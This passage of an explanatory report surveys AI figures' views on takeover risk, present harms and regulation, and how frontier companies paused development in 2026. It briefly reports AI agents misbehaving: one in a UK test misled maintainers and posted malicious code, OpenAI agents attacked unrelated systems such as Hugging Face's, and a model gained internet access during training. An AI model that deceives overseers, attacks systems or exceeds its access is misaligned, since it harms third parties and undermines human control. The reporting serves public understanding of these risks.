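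Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments might step in. A week later he told a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

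The two estimates are consistent if most of the danger lies in the second and third years. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 50% over all three, it would be about 25% in each of the other two. Christiano said that much of the risk would come later. He was much less worried in April 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% with no time limit.

Christiano told the podcast that he had changed his view because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Both are good reasons to expect very capable AI soon. They are weaker evidence about whether it will turn on people, which his estimate also depends on. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", overstates Christiano's claim. He thought it reasonably likely that many people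 would die in a takeover, but put the chance of a takeover at no more than 50%.

### The critics and the harms already here

Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini and Whittaker start from what companies do with AI now. TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, her profile for the 2023 list, summarises a paper in which she, Bender, Mitchell and others argued that the biases in language models came from a choice to put speed ahead of safety. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after she refused to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

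Buolamwini works on facial recognition and its use in policing, education and health care, according to MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023*. In 2018 she and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1%. Errors like these matter when police rely on related software. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match.

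Whittaker is mainly concerned about the power of a few large companies. She argues that modern AI depends on data and computing resources these companies gathered through the surveillance business, so the spread of AI strengthens them. In March 2025 she warned that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf across many programs, threaten privacy and security because they need broad access to messages, payments and calendars.

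Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists named to the 2023 list (Princeton University, 2023), compare AI to electricity and the internet in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing a method is quick but organisations take decades to adapt their work to it, which gives society time to respond. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do great damage only if people give it access and authority, and that people can withhold both by ordinary means such as audits, access limits and security engineering.

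### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that it focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. They argue that politicians and journalists have limited time, so a frightening story about the future may crowd out a duller one about hiring software. They also argue that talk of what "AI" might do can hide the fact that companies decide what to build and sell.

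Safety researchers answer that a society can deal with more than one risk. Hinton's 2025 essay covers lost jobs, inequality, cybercrime and faked election videos before loss of control. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. People who read about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

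That weakens the claim that extinction stories crowd out other concerns in the public's mind. They may still crowd out other concerns in research grants and legislators' time, since money and hours spent on one problem are unavailable for another. It also doesn't answer the critics' complaint about responsibility, which seems to be their better point. A phrase like "AI might escape our control" leaves out that particular companies chose to build it and connect it to the internet.

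Despite their quarrels, the camps share some concerns. Hassabis criticizes people who move fast and break things, and Gebru makes a similar complaint about speed and safety. Altman fears that one company could use AI to impose its worldview on everyone. Whittaker has a similar fear, but she thinks the concentration of power is already well advanced and that companies like Altman's are responsible for it.

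### Have the critics' claims about AI's limits held up?

The claim that language models are weak has not held up. TIME summarised "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper co-written by Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, as arguing that they are little more than high-powered autocomplete. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years.

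Bender can reply that her point was about meaning, and that a system might produce a correct proof without understanding it. She may be right, but that no longer helps show that the danger is imaginary, because the agent in the British test misled the project's maintainers whether or not it understood what a lie is. Better models don't refute the paper's warnings about bias, which were never claims that models would stay weak.

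Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up better because it is mainly about how fast institutions change. Even if a machine can prove a famous theorem in an afternoon, a hospital may still take ten years to reorganise its work around AI. Their confidence in ordinary safeguards is easier to challenge, since it depends on companies maintaining them. Christiano told the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

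## What do they want governments and companies to do?

By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress to require safety testing of the most capable AI models. Each had asked for something similar in 2023 and for much less in between. Some officials on the lists introduced testing programmes or binding rules, but their successors narrowed several of these. The pauses in AI development in 2026 were the companies' own decisions.

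### How the company heads changed position

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. At another Senate hearing, on 8 May 2025, the Republican chairman Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, but a licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting his own earlier idea.

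OpenAI changed course again in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on the company's behalf for mandatory rules on the few frontier laboratories, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. But he didn't propose a licence or say who could refuse a release, though Altman had been definite about that in 2023.

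There is another reason for caution about OpenAI's conversion. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. Lehane now counts the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported.

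Amodei explained his own changes more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He believed the risks had since arrived, and he wanted outside testers to check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

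That account leaves out Amodei's first proposal, which he made in July 2023 at a Senate hearing where Bengio and Russell also testified. He said that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by government experts, and he compared AI to cars and aeroplanes then too. So he began with compulsory testing, fell back on disclosure and then returned to testing. He partly acknowledges this in his June essay, where he writes that disclosure and similar measures had felt like "all that was possible".

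Amodei has been more consistent on state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Amodei criticized the idea in the New York Times as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his position in November 2026 that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Altman, by contrast, complained to the Senate in 2025 that it is difficult to comply with 50 different sets of rules.

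In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added two demands that go beyond testing finished models. He wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human involvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

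Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had dismissed the pause that Musk, Russell and Bengio called for in 2023. He argued that using the weak models of that time to study the dangers of strong ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but legislators could also have used the time, and in June he had complained that Congress might take several years to act.

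Congress has shown little enthusiasm for Amodei's ideas. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggested the prospects might improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although President Trump could still resist.

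Zuckerberg has spent more effort defending open models, which anyone can download and modify, than asking for rules. In a public letter in July 2024, he argued that openness lets more people find faults and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a government order to withdraw it would come too late. A year later he retreated slightly, writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

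### SB 1047, the bill that divided them

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024, and people who had spoken about regulation in general terms then had to support or oppose a specific bill. He argued that Congress was failing to act and that the bill would legally require the large companies to keep safety promises they had already made. Its sponsors included Revanur's Encode Justice and the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

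The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and keep the ability to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Musk called it a tough call but said California should probably pass it, even though it would have applied to xAI. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, opposed it, arguing that developers would stop releasing the open models universities depend on because they would be punished for what other people did with them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected that the law should regulate uses of AI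 rather than the technology itself, just as an electric motor can be used in a blender or a guided bomb.

Li's objection was better than Ng's. Universities themselves were exempt under the cost threshold, but they rely on models that large companies give away. Ng's comparison to a motor is less convincing because somebody has to build a bomb around a motor, while a sufficiently capable model might give dangerous help to anyone who asks.

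OpenAI also opposed the bill, telling Wiener in August 2024 that Congress should handle frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Kokotajlo and another former employee replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI's argument is weaker now that Lehane urges states to keep legislating until Congress acts.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it, mainly so that the state would punish companies for disasters instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

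Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He asked Li and other experts to advise him on an alternative. In a June 2025 report, they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it. According to TensorFeed, Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

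| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish with deletions and follow | Publish and follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
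| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 selects models by computing power, as SB 1047 did, so Newsom's complaint about singling out large models can't have been decisive. The bigger change is that under SB 53 a company largely writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. OpenAI (2026) published such a document in May, explaining how its practices fit both the California law and a European code. Amodei's June proposal would restore much of what Wiener gave up, including outside checks and a way to stop a dangerous release.

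### What the officials did in office

Britain and the United States chose to test models through agreements with companies. Hogarth became chair of the UK's taskforce in June 2023, when it had £100 million and very few AI researchers. He recruited specialists, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has published useful evidence, including the test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code. But Hogarth never had the legal power to make companies hand over models or to prevent their release.

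Raimondo, as commerce secretary, set up the American institute in late 2023, and Kelly became its first director. NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024) describes her as one of the lead drafters of President Biden's executive order on AI. In August 2024 her institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Kelly left within weeks. She later joined Anthropic to run its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. A government tester who may later work for a developer has a conflict of interest, though Kelly's move doesn't show that she had favoured Anthropic.

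In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It continued to test models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By August 2026, TIME listed the center's acting head as Arvind Raman, who also directed its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

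Raimondo also tried to keep advanced chips from China. Her department restricted their sale in October 2022 and tightened the rules repeatedly. Huang, whose company Nvidia lost sales, called the controls a failure in 2025. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei, by contrast, called for chip controls in his January 2026 essay, according to Semafor, and by November he was backing three bills in Congress to strengthen them.

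Sacks thought heavy regulation would make America lose its lead over China. As White House AI adviser, he helped write the administration's July 2025 plan to speed up data centre construction and cut rules. He also supported overriding state AI laws. After the Senate refused, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. This accusation doesn't fit SB 53 well, because most of the bill's duties apply only to large companies.

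Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. The administration has since become somewhat more willing to intervene. In June Amodei welcomed an executive order that gave the government a larger role in AI, and in November he noted that a White House accord recommended steps similar to his own plan for evaluators inside companies.

The European Union went furthest in making safety duties compulsory. Breton helped push through its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. He resigned that September, soon after TIME named him, in a dispute with the Commission's president. Virkkunen took over technology policy in December and oversaw a code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the act. In November 2025, however, she proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

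China's rules are stricter about releases but have a different aim. Under Zhuang Rongwen, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules in 2023 that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. This resembles the prior approval Altman once recommended, except that officials largely check for political content.

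Khan used existing competition law. In January 2024 her Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over details of their investments and partnerships. A year later its staff warned that such deals could tie start-ups to their investors and deprive rivals of computing power. Khan left office that month, before the inquiry had led to a case. Kak, who had advised her at the commission, wants regulators to block mergers and stop cloud companies from using their infrastructure to favour their own AI. Whittaker, who has criticised surveillance, puts more emphasis on strict privacy laws.

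### The pauses of 2026

In an accident during a test in the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reported early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's own safety policy required a pause. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped some of its work for two weeks, its first such pause for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026).

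Anthropic saw no need to follow. It claimed that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a pause with rival laboratories. No joint pause had followed by early December. Amodei has pointed out that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

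OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It then cut off all live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must now also review a model before the company uses it internally, and again before its release. These changes are more lasting than a two-week pause, but OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass these reviews.

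On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. As quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

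The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The six-week delay may still cost Anthropic a good deal commercially, but its smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. In the group's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the step but argued that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

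Bengio doubts that frontier AI companies will restrain themselves. On 8 October, he addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepted that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model out. He didn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. Five days later, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that Bengio and Hinton had signed a letter asking for such a regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public.

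Bengio warned his readers and also tried to recruit them, saying that LawZero and similar groups needed people like them. One objection is that if the most careful researchers leave, less careful ones will train the next models. OpenAI's August pause supports that objection, because a safety policy written by its own staff required the pause. But OpenAI was already rewriting that policy when it announced the pause, and the people who stay will have to make sure the new version can still stop a model.
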